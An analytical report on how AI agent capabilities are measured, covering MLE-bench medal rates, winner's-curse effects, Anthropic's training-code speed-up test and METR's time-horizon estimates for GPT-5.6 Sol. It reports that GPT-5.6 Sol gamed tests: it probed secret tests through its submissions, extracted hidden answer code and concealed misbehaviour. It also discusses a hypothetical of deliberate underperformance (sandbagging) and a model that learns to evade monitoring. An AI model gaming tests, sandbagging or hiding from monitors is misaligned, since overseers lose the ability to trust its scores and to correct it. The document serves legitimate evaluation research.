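Praxist's medal rate is closer to a pass@k figure than to the result of a single attempt, so the table does not show that Praxist is better than MLEvolve. For each competition, Li and colleagues report the highest-scoring attempt that passed their own integrity checks. They rejected 90,423 attempts during the project and excluded any that built on contaminated work, but the remaining attempts still gave Praxist many chances at each medal. They decline to compare their figures with the public leaderboard because its entries follow different rules.

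The choice of attempt may have affected the share of medals that were gold even more than the total number of medals. Praxist won 60 medals, 49 of them gold, across all 75 competitions. The agent in *Pro² Agent* won 57 medals, 19 of them gold, in a single run with 48 hours per competition. The two agents used different models and scaffolds, so the way Li and colleagues selected attempts may explain only part of the gap.

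Li and colleagues ran Claude Code themselves on the same machines as Praxist. After a check for severe cheating, five of Claude Code's 75 results had no accepted score. Li and colleagues counted these as no medal, which gives Claude Code a medal rate of 73.3%. Excluding the five would raise the rate to 78.6%. If all five had earned medals without cheating, Claude Code would have tied with Praxist at 80.0%.

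Known leaks can't explain all of Disarray's lead over MLEvolve, which is more than ten points. Four MLE-bench competitions reveal test answers, but only the one about free pizza is among the 22 easier competitions, and it is worth 4.5 points. Disarray also combined four models from three companies, which may account for the rest of the lead.

Several other differences can move a result up or down:

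- **Computing power.** MARS won medals in 56.0% of all 75 competitions. MARS+, a version that runs two searches at once on two faster GPUs, won them in 62.7%.
- **Preparation.** According to *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), one leading agent, ML-Master 2.0, started with lessons drawn from 407 Kaggle competitions outside the benchmark.
- **Feedback.** The developers of the agent in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) could see its grades between rounds and changed the agent in response. They report the best medal recorded for each competition and caution that this doesn't estimate the result of a single attempt.
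- **Choice of competitions.** Xin and colleagues ran their agent once on seven competitions and reported a medal rate of 85.7%, against 71.4% for its closest rivals. That is six medals against five.
- **Missing runs.** Chan and colleagues count unfinished runs as failures for some leaderboard entries, so an agent whose developers submitted incomplete results may be better than its score.

Even under identical conditions, the top score on a leaderboard would probably overstate the leading agent's ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse. When many agents have similar abilities, the one in first place is usually there partly because the tasks happened to suit it. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the paper estimates that luck adds 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. It also finds that the benchmark can't reliably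 separate the top 13 of its 173 entries.

For agents of equal ability, this error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, N:

overstatement of the top score ≈ δ / √N

Here δ depends on how many agents are close to the top and how much their results vary. A leaderboard with the same δ as SWE-bench Verified, but 22 tasks instead of 500, would overstate the winner's score by about 4.3 points, or roughly one competition. MLEvolve's and Claude Code's results differ by only 1.5 points.

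### Anthropic's training-code task

A test with no maximum score makes it easier to measure how far an agent has surpassed the experts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes one such test, which the company runs on every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It does this by repeatedly rewriting and timing the code.

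Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The table applies these speed-ups to code that originally took an hour to run. It also converts them to a scale like the one METR uses for running times on RE-Bench, where the original code scores 0 and the researcher's result scores 1. The third row is a hypothetical case in which Mythos Preview deliberately underperforms.

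| Who did the work | Speed-up | New running time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3x | 20 minutes | 0.79 |
| Skilled researcher | 4x | 15 minutes | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, holding back | 6x | 10 minutes | 1.29 |
| Mythos Preview | 52x | 69 seconds | 2.85 |

In the hypothetical case, the model's code would take almost nine times as long to run as its best version but would still beat the researcher's. An evaluator comparing it only with the human result would see nothing wrong. Knowing that an earlier model had achieved a 52x speedup would lead them to ask why this one had stopped at 6x.

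Anthropic warns against reading much into the size of the speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was. It considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with a person on the same task. The human figure is less reliable than the models' figures, because Anthropic doesn't say how many people it is based on or how much their results varied, and someone with several weeks might get well past 4x.

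Anthropic also compared people and agents on an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored 23% after about a week, while a group of Claude agents scored 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

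Whether a model scores above or below human level can also depend on which human decisions the evaluator picks. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

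### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

A scoring rule can affect a result far more than any uncertainty in the human data. In a June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's time horizon, all from the same attempts at the same tasks:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
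| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

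The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while doubling every human time would only double the time horizon. Better human data would therefore have done little to settle how capable this model was. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Under the other two rules, the model would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

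No rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating recovers a model's true success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three fail honestly and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model had worked honestly on the last three, it might have completed all of them or none, so its true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Discarding attempts in GPT-5.6 Sol's case also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

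Counting cheating as failure can give a capable model a low score, much as sandbagging does. METR looks for cheating by using language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. An evaluator who saw only the final figure of 11.3 hours would not know how much it depended on the reviewers' decisions.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The higher two also exceed 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that level unreliable because its tasks are too short.

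### Thresholds for AI research ability

Companies still have to decide whether a model is dangerous when tests can't measure the danger. Their thresholds for AI research are based more on human work than on benchmark scores. Anthropic, for example, has used the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work as a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, sets the High threshold for AI self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on a family of three models that includes Sol, concludes that none of them reaches this threshold, though it treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

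METR likewise concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, the level above High. Because its own measurement was unreliable, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the model was not far ahead of its rivals. However, sandbagging on many tests would have lowered the other scores too, and a trend can't rule out a sudden jump in one model's ability. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

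Anthropic supplements saturated benchmarks with evidence from its own staff. In March 2026, it asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Because the survey compares people with and without AI, rather than people against AI, it can still be used to measure progress after models pass the experts. But it relies on employees' impressions, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

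*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends measuring the most an agent can do with ample resources, instead of its average score. Evaluators might step in when an agent runs into an obstacle unrelated to the skill they want to test, such as a CAPTCHA. The best of many attempts is useful evidence of the most an agent can do, though it would be unfair to use in a ranking. One excellent result can reveal an ability that an expert-level average hides, but if an agent holds back on every attempt, its best result will understate its ability too.

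METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. The model cheated and concealed misbehavior, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company shared with METR. METR reasons that this monitoring would probably also catch more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It would be more worried by a later model that showed far less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that an outside test before release can't rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.
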